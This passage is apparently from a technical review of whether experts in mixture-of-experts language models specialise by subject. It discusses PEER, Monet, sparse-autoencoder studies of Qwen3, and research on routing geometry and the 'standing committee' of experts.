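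In a further experiment with ten experts, the researchers tested whether such roles affect behaviour. They identified the expert most associated with a quality such as creativity or clarity, then assigned all of the router's weight to it. More than 60% of the judgements that had been wrong without that expert became correct.

Making the experts more distinct did not make the reward models more accurate overall. In the five-expert test, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. Most of the drop was in the academic and professional areas, where the strongest expert for a prompt often did not receive the most weight. The experts had become more specialised, but the router did not make full use of this. The same could happen in a language model with hundreds of experts, where specialisation might keep increasing while the loss stayed flat or rose. However, linear scorers on a frozen model are very different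 from the experts in a language model, and the correlation penalty forces them apart in a way that ordinary language-model training does not.

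## The case that very large expert pools split knowledge into unreadable pieces

Experts can keep specialising after every familiar subject has its own expert, but each then covers a smaller part of any subject a reader would recognise. The layer described at the start has 16 full-size experts, each with 4,096 hidden units, or neurons, so dividing it as finely as possible would give 65,536 experts of one neuron each. That layer would be a very wide feed-forward network with a router that decides which neurons to compute. Working out what an expert does would then mean working out what a single neuron does, which is an old and difficult problem because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

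An expert consisting of one neuron can only measure how far the hidden state points in one direction and add a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. On the fragmentation view, a model would therefore spread its knowledge of chemistry over a great many of these experts.

### A million experts with one neuron each

Xu Owen He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, built a layer of this kind at Google DeepMind. The scaling law of Krajewski and colleagues implied that ever finer experts would keep lowering the loss, and PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval) goes to the limit. Expert i has an input vector uᵢ, an output vector vᵢ and a nonlinear function σ:

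eᵢ(x) = σ(uᵢ · x) vᵢ

The largest version has 1,048,576 experts, which is 1,024 × 1,024. An ordinary router would need over a million dot products per token to score them all. PEER avoids this with product keys, a search method that Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019. The experts sit in a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Each row and each column has its own short vector, or sub-key, and an expert's key consists of its row's sub-key followed by its column's. For each token, the layer works as follows:

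1. A small network turns the hidden state into a query vector, which the layer splits into two halves.
2. The layer compares the first half with the 1,024 row sub-keys and the second half with the 1,024 column sub-keys. This takes 2,048 comparisons instead of 1,048,576, and each involves vectors of half the length.
3. It keeps the 16 best rows and the 16 best columns, which cross at 256 experts.
4. It adds the row and column scores for each of these 256 experts and selects the best 16.
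5. A softmax over the 16 scores gives the weights. The layer runs the 16 neurons and adds up their weighted outputs.
6. Eight heads do all this in parallel, each with its own query but the same pool of experts. The layer adds their results together.

The shortcut finds the same 16 experts as a full search. If an expert's row is not among the best 16, the 16 experts in its column that sit in those rows all score higher, so it can't be in the top 16. The same argument applies to columns.

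Each token therefore uses at most 128 neurons, or 0.012% of the pool, and the average expert runs on about one token in 8,192. In effect, the layer builds a small feed-forward network for each token from a shared pool of neurons.

Xu Owen He replaced the feed-forward layer in only the middle block of each model. With the larger of two training budgets, the best dense model reached a perplexity of 18.31 on the C4 web text dataset. A model with 128 full-size experts in the middle block reached 17.12, and one with PEER reached 16.45.

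### How much of the pool gets used

A pool this large might be mostly idle, so Xu Owen He added up the router weight that each expert received over the C4 validation text. Let zᵢ be expert i's share of the total. The unevenness of the layer is

U = log N + Σ zᵢ log zᵢ

The unevenness, U, is 0 when all the experts have equal shares. The effective number of experts, N × e^(−U), is the number of equally used experts that would give the same spread. For example, four experts with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an unevenness of 0.17, which is equivalent to 3.4 equally used experts. The table applies this conversion to the PEER results, assuming natural logarithms. All four models normalise the query, rescaling its numbers over each batch so that the router uses the pool more evenly.

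| Experts | Perplexity | Experts used at least once | Unevenness | Effective experts | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 23.47 | 100% | 0.30 | 12,100 | 74% |
| 65,536 | 22.55 | 100% | 0.44 | 42,200 | 64% |
| 262,144 | 21.47 | 100% | 0.66 | 135,000 | 52% |
| 1,048,576 | 20.64 | 100% | 1.06 | 363,000 | 35% |

The pool grew 64-fold, while the effective number of experts grew about 30-fold. The growth in the effective number shrank with each fourfold increase in the pool, from a factor of 3.5 to 3.2 and then 2.7. Without query normalisation, the largest pool had an unevenness of 1.52, or about 229,000 effective experts, and its perplexity was only slightly worse, at 20.73.

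The growing unevenness could come from specialisation as well as from waste. Some concepts are thousands of times more common than others, so a pool with one expert per concept would be extremely uneven. Perplexity also kept falling, which suggests that the additional experts were useful.

Xu Owen He measured how much the router used each expert but did not examine what any expert responds to. PEER is strong evidence that a model can make good use of hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, but it does not show whether anyone could read them.

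The design gives reasons to expect either answer. If the arguments for sparser routing hold, there is little benefit in storing several concepts in a neuron that runs on only one token in 8,192, and the neuron could store a single narrow concept instead.

The grid makes this harder because the router can't score each expert independently. Suppose rows stand for topics and columns for languages, and one head selects the experts for biology in French and maths in Korean. Their scores add up to the same total as the scores for biology in Korean and maths in French, since both pairs use the same two rows and two columns. At least one expert in the second pair must therefore score at least as high as the lower-scoring expert in the first, so, ties aside, the head selects it too. Some experts will run only because of their position in the grid. Training can make such an expert's output close to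 zero on those tokens, but anyone who interpreted the expert only by when the router selects it would be misled.

### Reading neurons in groups

Groups of neurons might still be readable even if single neurons are too small to interpret. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in six models with experts of ordinary size, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. It treated all the neurons in a layer's routed experts as one pool, much as someone trying to interpret PEER would have to.

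They took documents of five kinds (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code) and divided each kind into two halves. They scored each neuron by the total size of its contributions to the layer's output, where the size on each token is the neuron's activation times its expert's router weight times the length of its output vector. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. The sets from two halves of the same kind shared 58–74% of their neurons, while sets from different kinds shared 15–24%. Two random sets would share about 6%.

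These neurons were spread unevenly across experts. With a stricter cut of 1%, a tenth of the experts held 53–84% of each set. But the overlap between halves averaged 22–40 percentage points more, depending on the model, than chance would produce with the same number of neurons per expert, so the halves matched on particular neurons as well as on experts.

This fits the fragmentation view quite well. A set of neurons linked to medicine can be stable even though it spans several experts that also handle other subjects. But "medicine" may be too simple a name for the set. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form answers on the same content, the two sets of neurons overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with over 60% within each format. A stable set also doesn't make its individual neurons readable, because each could respond to many unrelated things and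 still be among the most active on medical text every time.

### Monet's labelled experts

In *MONET* ("mixture of monosemantic experts for transformers"), Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) gave every layer 262,144 experts, hoping that such a large pool would make experts more readable. They argue that conventional models have too few experts for each to hold a single concept.

Storing that many separate experts in every layer would take too much memory. With hidden states of 2,048 numbers, a million PEER experts need 4.3 billion parameters per layer. Monet instead builds its experts out of interchangeable parts. In one version, each layer stores 512 first halves, which map the hidden state to an expert's hidden units, and 512 second halves, which map the hidden units back. Any first half can go with any second half, which gives 512 × 512 experts:

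Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Here Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to first half i, and Vⱼ and cⱼ to second half j. The router scores first halves and second halves separately, and an expert's weight is the product of the weights of its two halves. In another version, each of the two supplies half of the hidden units and half of the output. Averaged over eight benchmarks, this version scored within about one percentage point of dense models of similar total size.

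Each layer has only 1,024 parts to train, and the experts are the ways of pairing them, so "262,144 experts" overstates how many separate experts there are. In the first version, the 512 experts that share a first half compute the same hidden activations and differ only in how they use them. An expert has a high weight only when the router gives both of its parts high scores, so any narrow meaning it has may come from the overlap of two broader ones. If so, Monet is an example of meaning moving to combinations, even though its designers present each combination as an expert.

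Park and colleagues display eight labelled experts from four models. They list each expert's eight to ten tokens with the highest router weights, along with some surrounding text. One expert's list consists of parts of chemical formulas, and another's of American states and their abbreviations. They describe one expert in a model trained on code as handling strings across several programming languages.

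The most informative comparison is between two experts that respond to the token "Bay", one mostly in "Bayesian" and the other mostly in "Bay Area". The model processes text from left to right, so the router selects an expert before the model reaches "esian" and has to use earlier words, such as a mention of order statistics. This is good evidence that the router responds to context and not just to the token.

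The label for the second expert is much less convincing. Park and colleagues call it "Bay Areas", but only three of its ten tokens are "Bay". The other seven are "Water", in names such as the San Diego County Water Authority and the South Florida Water Management District, so "Regional public bodies" would fit most of the list better.

Eight experts are also a tiny sample, and Park and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they chose them. A pool of 262,144 would contain some interpretable experts even if most were not, and the lists show only the strongest responses. Park and colleagues also had a chat version of the model describe its own experts. One expert responds to the end of the word "cartilage", and the model's descriptions of it include a thin protective membrane and the outer layer of cells in animals, plants and fungi. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they tested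 these self-descriptions only by example and did not measure their accuracy.

Even with perfect labels, a reader would have many active experts to consider for each token. In the sample output that Park and colleagues publish with their code, each of the seven tokens for "City and County of San Francisco", including the start marker, has between 11 and 102 active experts.

### What happens when groups of Monet experts go missing

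Better evidence comes from experiments that remove experts. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 academic subjects if its router probability there was at least twice as high as in any other. They deleted one subject's experts at a time and tested the model on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points in the targeted subject and by about 0.2 points in the others. The largest drop in a targeted subject was 5.5 points, in chemistry, while the drop in law was 0.8 points.

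The model originally scored about 35% on questions where guessing gives 25%, so the average loss of 2.7 points is roughly a quarter of its advantage over guessing. But the results for individual subjects are noisy. The engineering scores all move in steps of 0.7 points, which suggests a test of around 145 questions, so the 4.1-point fall in engineering amounts to only about six answers.

The result was clearer for programming languages. Park and colleagues measured how often at least one of 100 attempts at a problem succeeded. The first column of figures shows the change in this rate for the language whose experts they deleted, and the second shows the average change for the other five languages.

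| Experts deleted | Change in that language (points) | Average change in the others (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

The main results do not include a comparison with deleting the same number of experts at random, but the languages act as controls for one another. Deleting the Python experts seriously damaged Python performance but had very little effect on Java, so the damage cannot be explained only by these experts being important to the model in general.

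All these tests remove large groups. On average, 2.2% of Monet's experts passed the test for each academic subject, or about 5,800 per layer. An expert can pass for only one subject, so the 14 groups together contain about 31% of the pool, and the rest have no subject by this standard. To reduce toxic language, Park and colleagues deleted experts whose router weights rose with the toxicity of the text. Removing 4.1% of the pool, or roughly 10,700 experts per layer, lowered the probability of a toxic response to toxic prompts from 93% to 77%, with no loss on the benchmarks. Removing 14.4% lowered it to 56% but reduced benchmark scores by about one point.

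The deletions are therefore good evidence that groups of experts are readable, but little evidence about whether individual experts are. Someone looking for the model's knowledge of chemistry could find it, but it would be in thousands of pieces in every layer. The fragmentation view predicts this pattern.

It is also hard to attribute the result to the size of the pool. Park and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the router for putting most of its weight on one choice, and the main Monet experiments all use 262,144 experts. Their comparison with OLMoE, where no expert passed the twofold test, changes the architecture, the training data and the loss along with the expert count. The PEER experiments varied the number of experts, but no one examined what individual experts had learned.

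### What one expert holds in a layer of 128

Experts in deployed models are far larger than PEER's, and *SAE Interprets MoE* gives the most detailed account of what they contain. As well as ranking experts' contributions to each sparse autoencoder latent in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the study identifies which experts make them. The method relies on a convenient piece of algebra. A latent's activation is the dot product of a fixed vector w with the layer's output, plus a constant b. The output is itself a weighted sum of the experts' outputs uⱼ, with router weights gⱼ, so the activation splits exactly into one term per expert:

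f = Σ gⱼ (w · uⱼ) + b

The researchers calculated each expert's share of a latent after setting negative contributions to zero. For example, if three experts contribute 3, 1.5 and −0.5, their shares are 67%, 33% and 0%. They averaged each expert's share over 1.5 billion tokens, then rescaled the averages so that the 128 experts' shares of each latent add up to 100%. An expert "dominates" a latent if its share is at least 20%. Unlike the averages by rank, these averages track particular experts across texts.

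The researchers trained a separate autoencoder with 1,048,576 latents for each of three layers. Most latents had just one dominant expert.

| Layer (of 48) | One dominant expert | Two | Three or more | None | Output variance the autoencoder misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.4% | 32.5% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 12.6% |
| 30 | 62.1% | 23.0% | 1.3% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 46 | 56.7% | 36.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 7.6% |

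20% is a low threshold for calling an expert "dominant". An expert with a quarter of a latent's activation would be its only dominant expert if many others each contributed a small part of the rest. But an even split would give each expert less than 1%, so the experts do divide the work. Different experts also dominate largely different latents. At layer 30, 40% of all pairs of experts have no dominated latent in common, and even the pair with the most overlap shares under 10% of their combined set.

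The same figures can be used to estimate how many latents are linked to each expert. At layer 30, counting each latent once per dominant expert, up to three, gives about 1.17 million links, or an average of roughly 9,200 for each of the 128 experts. The researchers' own count gives a mean of 9,170, a median of 7,395 and a minimum of 224.

An expert in this model therefore handles many features. The exact number depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researchers set at a million latents, and an autoencoder often splits one concept over several latents. Still, an expert has only 768 hidden neurons and dominates about 12 latents for each one. If even a fraction of those latents are distinct concepts, the neurons can't each represent only one concept, whatever the probes of Herbst and colleagues suggest about the best neuron for a chosen concept.

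Many of these bundles have a theme. The researchers sampled up to 2,000 latents from each expert at layer 30 and had GPT-5.5 write a short explanation of each one. GPT-5.5 based each explanation on ten passages where the latent was active and a list of the tokens the latent makes more or less likely. For four experts, it then judged how many explanations fitted a proposed theme. The last column gives the same figure for latents from the other 127 experts.

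| Expert | Theme | Its latents that fit | Other experts' latents that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

The Java expert's latents include import statements and Android libraries, while the front-end expert's include page layout and browser events. Testing only whether experts specialise in code would have put both in the same category.

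These four are among the clearest examples, but the study also gives a label for every expert in the layer, so it is much easier to judge than Monet's eight examples. GPT-5.5 wrote each label from the most common words in that expert's explanations. Many labels are coherent, such as "legal documents and proceedings". At least ten join themes with no obvious connection, including "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics" and "Python competitive programming and Star Wars", which makes those experts polysemantic by the usual definition. Some mixing is to be expected when 128 experts have to cover everything the layer does, as Dai and colleagues argued about layers of 8 or 16 experts.

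GPT-5.5 also sorted the 128 labels into eleven domains of very unequal size.

| Domain | Experts | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 28 | Command-line configuration and system administration |
| Text form | 21 | Sentence endings and punctuation |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 | Statistical analysis and research methods |
| Applied science | 18 | Food chemistry and nutrition |
| Language | 8 | Idioms and figurative comparisons |
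| Culture and recreation | 7 | Entertainment media and reviews |
| Entities and identifiers | 7 | Numeric strings and identifiers |
| Safety and advice | 5 | Refusals and safety requests |
| Commerce | 5 | Monetary amounts and pricing |
| Society and law | 5 | Political economy and social policy |
| Time and place | 4 | Physical geography and weather |

Text form, language, and entities and identifiers would not appear in a list of school subjects, yet together they have 36 experts, more than a quarter of the layer. Art appears in only one label, alongside animals.

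The exact number of domains means little, because the prompt specified about ten groups and allowed between 6 and 13. The domains' sizes may also partly reflect the researchers' choice of text. A quarter of the autoencoder's training data came from a collection of worked reasoning. An autoencoder tends to learn finer latents for material that is common in its training data, and the labels depend on those latents. The researchers suggest that more of the model's experts specialise in code and mathematics because its training data was rich in them, but they could not check this because the Qwen team has not published the data mixture.

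One result supports the labels and depends less on these choices. Of the 20 pairs of experts at layer 30 that share the most latents, 19 fall within a single domain, compared with 13% of all pairs. Shared latents feed into both experts' labels, which makes the labels more likely to match, but in these pairs they make up only about 12% of a typical expert's set.

The study includes no test of cause, such as removing the Java expert to see whether the model gets worse at Java. The autoencoder also does not capture a quarter of the variance in the output at layer 30, and the experts may divide up that part differently.

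Even so, the autoencoder weakens the worry that experts this small are unreadable simply because of their size. Its dictionary has 1,048,576 latents, as many as the largest PEER layer has experts, and it uses 100 at a time where PEER uses up to 128. Like a PEER expert, each latent has one input direction and one output direction, and latents can evidently have explanations such as "binary search loop condition". PEER's experts may still be harder to interpret than latents. An autoencoder only has to describe an existing output, while PEER's experts must together produce one that improves the model's predictions, and nothing in that task requires each expert's part to make sense separately.

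### Regular pieces without names

Experts can also split a category along regular lines that have no standard name. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, give a small example that can be checked by eye. They trained an autoencoder on 350,000 simple sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. A shared network compresses each sketch into 32 numbers, and a router picks one of several experts to redraw it. Training did not use the category names.

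With five active experts, the experts divide the drawings roughly by category. One draws snowflakes, another pencils and another mostly eyes, but one handles both faces and the cats that look like faces. With 23 active experts, several experts split a single category between them. Different experts draw horizontal pencils, vertical pencils and pencils at various angles, and several specialise in different ways of drawing a cat.

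Most of these pieces are easy to understand. Nikolic and colleagues show randomly chosen sketches for each expert, not just those with the strongest response, and the pattern is often obvious. Exceptions include an expert whose sample contains cats, a face, snowflakes and a pencil. However, an evaluation based on the five category names would treat the pencil experts as duplicates.

The finer division did not produce better drawings. In the main comparison, the error was lowest, at 15.7, with about seven active experts, and rose gradually with more. A version that had to assign one expert to each category had an error of 16.6, so the model benefited from choosing its own divisions. Nikolic and colleagues attribute the later decline mainly to a shortage of data. Each expert learns from an average of about 50,000 sketches when there are seven experts, but only about 15,000 when there are 23.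 The best number is uncertain, because another of their analyses puts it near five, and roughly half of the available experts never became active in training.

The best number of experts here has no bearing on a language model with hundreds of experts, which has far more data and far more to divide. But the pencils suggest how experts in a language model might seem to lose their meaning as their number grows. A person can recognise a slanted pencil immediately, but the equivalent distinction in text might be a position in a sentence or a habit of punctuation, which could take hundreds of examples to notice.

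## The case that experts follow hidden-state geometry rather than subjects

Labels such as "Java development" and "food chemistry" come from the people who study experts. The router works only from hidden states and a row of weights for each expert. Some researchers therefore argue that routers sort hidden states by their position in vector space, and that any match between an expert and a human subject is incidental. If they are right, adding experts could divide text more finely without making the experts more like specialists in the ordinary sense.

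### Early findings from Mixtral, OpenMoE and OLMoE

Two early studies of open models found little evidence that routers assign tokens to experts by subject. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) compares how Mixtral's router distributed text from different parts of the Pile among its 8 experts. In every layer, the distributions were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and only a collection of mathematics problems differed slightly. The clearest patterns were related to the form of the text. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, and neighbouring tokens often went to the same expert.

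*OpenMoE* (2024) describes a model with 32 experts per layer, most of which also did not specialise by subject. Its router sent each token to the same few experts almost regardless of context. The token "ed" went to the same experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". One expert's most common tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would". An expert that seemed to specialise in code and mathematics mainly received equals signs, line breaks and the word "and". Some experts did specialise in particular languages, but this may also reflect the tokens, since different languages use mostly different ones.

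Later that year, Muennighoff and colleagues reported much clearer specialisation in OLMoE. They used two measures:

domain specialisation = tokens from a domain that use the expert / all tokens from that domain

vocabulary specialisation = occurrences of a token that go to the expert / all occurrences of that token

For domains, the analysis counted all eight active experts, which gives a baseline of 12.5%. One expert in the first layer processed nearly 100% of arXiv tokens, and many others were well above or below 12.5% on arXiv papers or GitHub code. General web text was spread much more evenly across experts. In the same test, Mixtral's experts stayed close to their 25% baseline in every layer and domain.

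To measure vocabulary specialisation, Muennighoff and colleagues mostly counted only each token's highest-scoring expert, which lowers the baseline to 1.6%. In layer 7, one expert received 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 80% of "Holy", another received 95% of "Iraq" and 86% of "Egypt", and a third received 91% of "brother" and 78% of "daughter". Some of these figures may be based on as few as ten occurrences. Vocabulary specialisation was stronger in OLMoE than in Mixtral and increased with depth. In later layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the input token.

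In OLMoE, one expert that handled units such as "sq" and "GHz" was also active on scientific papers and code, while the expert for family words was active on books. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that domain and vocabulary specialisation are closely linked, because each domain has its own mix of words. OLMoE's subject preferences are therefore compatible with routers responding to tokens.

OLMoE has eight times as many experts as Mixtral and activates half as large a fraction of them, but expert count may not be the reason for the gap in domain specialisation. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers upcycled it from a dense model, so its experts began as copies. *OpenMoE* offers the same explanation, after finding strong token preferences in DeepSeekMoE, which was trained from scratch, but not in Mixtral. The OpenMoE model is also evidence against expert count alone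 as the explanation, since it has four times as many experts as Mixtral but hardly more domain specialisation. Training length also differs, at about 1.1 trillion tokens for OpenMoE and 5 trillion for OLMoE.

### Why similar hidden states reach the same experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a mathematical argument for the geometry view. Let P be the router's weight matrix, with one row per expert, and let h₁ and h₂ be the hidden states of two tokens. Because the router is linear, the difference between the tokens' scores is P(h₁ − h₂). If the hidden states are close, the scores must be close too.

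How close depends on which directions the router responds to. Let Π be the projection that keeps only the main directions in which hidden states vary, and I − Π the projection that keeps the rest. Then

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in the main directions. When nearly all the variation lies in those directions, the last term is small, so the distance between the hidden states limits how much their scores can differ.

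Tokens can have the same router scores without having similar hidden states. Suppose hidden states have two numbers and the router has two experts, with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Tokens at (2, 0) and (2.1, 0) are close together and have nearly equal scores. A token at (2, 9) is far from both, but it gets exactly the same scores as the first token because both rows have a zero in the second position.

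Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found this pattern in the middle layers of five models, using pairs of tokens from 16 passages of web text. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, while distant pairs could have similar or different ones. Passages with similar average hidden states also used similar experts, and a web passage and a mathematics passage were usually further apart than two passages of the same kind. This would produce experts that prefer mathematics even though nothing in the router represents mathematics as a subject.

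The abstract goes further and calls hidden-state similarity both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use. The distant pairs with similar scores show it is not necessary. It is only roughly sufficient, because a small change in scores can swap two experts near the selection cut-off. When the researchers kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Designs with many small active experts involve more of these lower-ranked choices, so coarse geometry may predict their routing less well.

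### What load balancing does to shared directions

The same study also has a result about the load-balancing loss. Suppose that every hidden state in a batch is the sum of a shared vector μ and a part ξ that differs from token to token. If μ raised one expert's score more than the others', it would do so for every token and overload that expert. In a simplified model with small scores, the balancing loss is therefore lowest when μ raises all the scores by the same amount. This changes neither the softmax nor the ranking, so μ does not affect the routing.

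This may explain why *Demons in the Detail* found that balancing over small batches removes domain preferences. In a batch of only Python, the features that mark text as Python are part of μ, so the balancing loss pushes the router to ignore them. In a large mixed batch, those features differ between tokens, and the router can use them. On this account, the training setup partly determines which aspects of the geometry affect routing.

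Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick looked for signs of this in finished models, but did not train any to test it. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, hidden states become more alike with depth, and the router responds less to the direction they share. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which were trained without that loss, do not show this suppression. However, their developers also used a different optimiser, the method that turns gradients into weight updates, and Trinity Mini's hidden states don't become more alike with depth. The comparison therefore can't show that the balancing loss caused the difference.

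### Unrelated texts, same experts

If routing follows hidden states, it should depend on context wherever hidden states do. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in computer code and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b used for the word in each case. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer but much less in later ones. The researchers attribute the context-independent routing in OpenMoE to insufficient training.

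Context doesn't always separate subjects, though. In one test, gpt-oss-20b read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. In the late layers, it used almost the same experts for both texts. Once it began to answer the exam question, the experts it used became less similar to those it had used for the Wimbledon passage.

The researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. It rose substantially on text that included the model's answers, so the discarded experts were important for generation even though they mattered little for reading the prompts.

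Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that the late layers represent what the model is about to write more than what it has read. The model starts its replies in a fixed format whatever the question, so different prompts could lead to similar hidden states. This explanation fits the end of a prompt naturally, but it is less obvious why it should apply to all 2,500 tokens of the Wimbledon passage. The effect was weaker without chat-formatting markers, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B showed no comparable effect. In models without the effect, repeating the input up to 12 times made expert use converge across subjects. Unrelated prompts can therefore get identical routing, but this isn't a general feature of expert models.

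The result was similar but milder in Ling-mini, another mixture-of-experts model. The model used similar experts while reading pairs of prompts that differed in concept, style or language. During generation, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged for others, and which pairs would diverge could not be predicted from the prompts. A study that examines routing only on prompts could easily miss specialisation that appears in the answers.

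The researchers also passed solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 language models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as two solutions to different problems by one model. The writing model's style apparently affected routing about as much as the problem did. This is evidence against experts that specialise in individual problems, but it doesn't test for experts that specialise in mathematics, because every problem was mathematical.

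### The standing committee

If all text has something in common, some experts might serve every subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report such a group and call it the standing committee. They identify it separately in each layer:

1. They sort the 57 subjects in MMLU into nine domains, such as chemistry, humanities, and business and law.
2. For each question, they record the router's weights at the last token, then average the weights over each domain.
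3. They rank the experts within each domain and keep those that are in the top k in more than 80% of domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
4. For each remaining expert, they calculate the average and the variance of its rank across domains. They drop it if another expert has both a better average and a lower variance.

Averaging their layer-by-layer results gives these figures:

| Model | Routed experts | Active | Shared | Average committee size | Average share of routing weight | Layers where the share exceeds half |
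|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 1.7 | 26% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 2.3 | 43% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 2.5 | 36% | 5 of 48 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues' figures show the committee receiving most of the routing weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, although they claim it does so consistently. Still, a quarter to two-fifths of the weight is a lot for two or three experts.

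Committees are no smaller in the model with more experts or the model with shared experts than in OLMoE. Qwen3 has twice as many experts as OLMoE with the same number active, and its committees are slightly larger and receive more weight. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routed experts also form larger committees than OLMoE's, although Dai and colleagues' reasoning implies that its two shared experts should have taken over the common work. Its committees also receive more weight, probably in part because each of its 6 active experts receives a larger share on average than each of OLMoE's 8. These comparisons can't rule out an effect of expert count or shared experts, because they cover only three models, which also differ in training.

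The study also reports Gini coefficients that rise across three models, but almost entirely because the fraction of active experts falls, so the rise is little evidence that larger pools concentrate routing even more. The coefficient is 0 when all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 when a few have nearly all of it. It was 0.90 in OLMoE, 0.92 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 in Qwen3. If every domain used the same k of a model's N experts equally, and no others, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, which is 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94 for these models.

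The committee might consist of experts for answering multiple-choice questions. At the last token, any two of the nine domains had about 93% of their top experts in common. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words, such as "Answer:", and the model is then about to produce a letter whatever the subject. If these prompts ended that way, their last tokens would have similar hidden states, and the geometry account would predict the same experts in every domain.

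Wang, Xu and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages. Small committees appeared again, receiving 12% to 66% of the routing weight, but their members were mostly different. In the 14 layers with published results for both kinds of text, only 8 of the 32 committee members from MMLU were also on the web-text committee. Chance would produce about one match, so some experts are used for both kinds of text, but the committee is much less permanent than its name implies.

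The fourth step of the definition may account for some of this turnover, because an expert can narrowly lose its place to another. That step also makes committee size a poor guide to how many experts the domains share. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert ranked first in all nine domains, so it was the only committee member, even if other experts were in the top eight in every domain. Committee membership also depends on k. When the researchers reduced k from 8 to 6 in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained.

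Suppressing the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut its MMLU accuracy from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and raised the share of questions with no answer from 3% to at least 36%. Even on the questions it answered, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the suppression disrupted its ability to give an answer and not just its knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare this with removing random experts or other frequently used ones. In Dai and colleagues' tests, blocking a router's preferred experts also harmed DeepSeekMoE, whether or not those experts belonged to a committee.

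The researchers also found that tokens such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and question marks repeatedly activate committee members, while technical terms are spread across many other experts. They conclude that a stable core of experts handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, and that the experts around it hold more specialised knowledge. The tokens support the claim about grammar better than the claim about reasoning, since an expert that responds to "Suppose" need not do any of the reasoning that follows.

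### Selection is not contribution

All of this evidence concerns which experts the router selects. A dense model sends every token through the same feed-forward network, yet it can answer questions about both law and chemistry. Similarly, an expert active on every subject may produce a different output for each. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure the tokens an expert promotes separately from those it receives, and *SAE Interprets MoE* traces contributions to individual autoencoder latents.

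Zhou and colleagues connect the two kinds of evidence. From the neurons they had identified as important for each kind of text, they selected the "single-purpose" ones, which were important for only one kind. An expert is "enriched" for medicine, for example, if medical neurons make up a larger share of its single-purpose neurons than of the whole layer's. Experts enriched for a given kind of text made up 13–23% of all experts, depending on the model, but held 66–83% of the single-purpose neurons for that kind.

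On new documents, enriched experts received a share of the routing that was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for the matching kind of text than for other kinds. Across experts, the median correlation between enrichment and routing preference ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 in the six models. Part of this correlation follows from the measure, because a neuron can't contribute when its expert is inactive. After Zhou and colleagues adjusted for how often the router used each expert, the median correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

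They also checked whether vocabulary could explain the result. When they counted only tokens that occur in every kind of text, most of the difference between kinds of text remained. So the word "the" in a medical document tends to engage different neurons from "the" in a program. This is hard to explain if experts respond only to token identity, but it fits the geometry account well, provided the hidden state of "the" carries information about the surrounding text.

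### Can geometry carry meaning?

A linear router's only input is the hidden state, so even a perfect chemistry expert would follow hidden-state geometry. The mathematical result therefore does not count against subject experts. The disagreement is about whether nearby hidden states have similar meanings.

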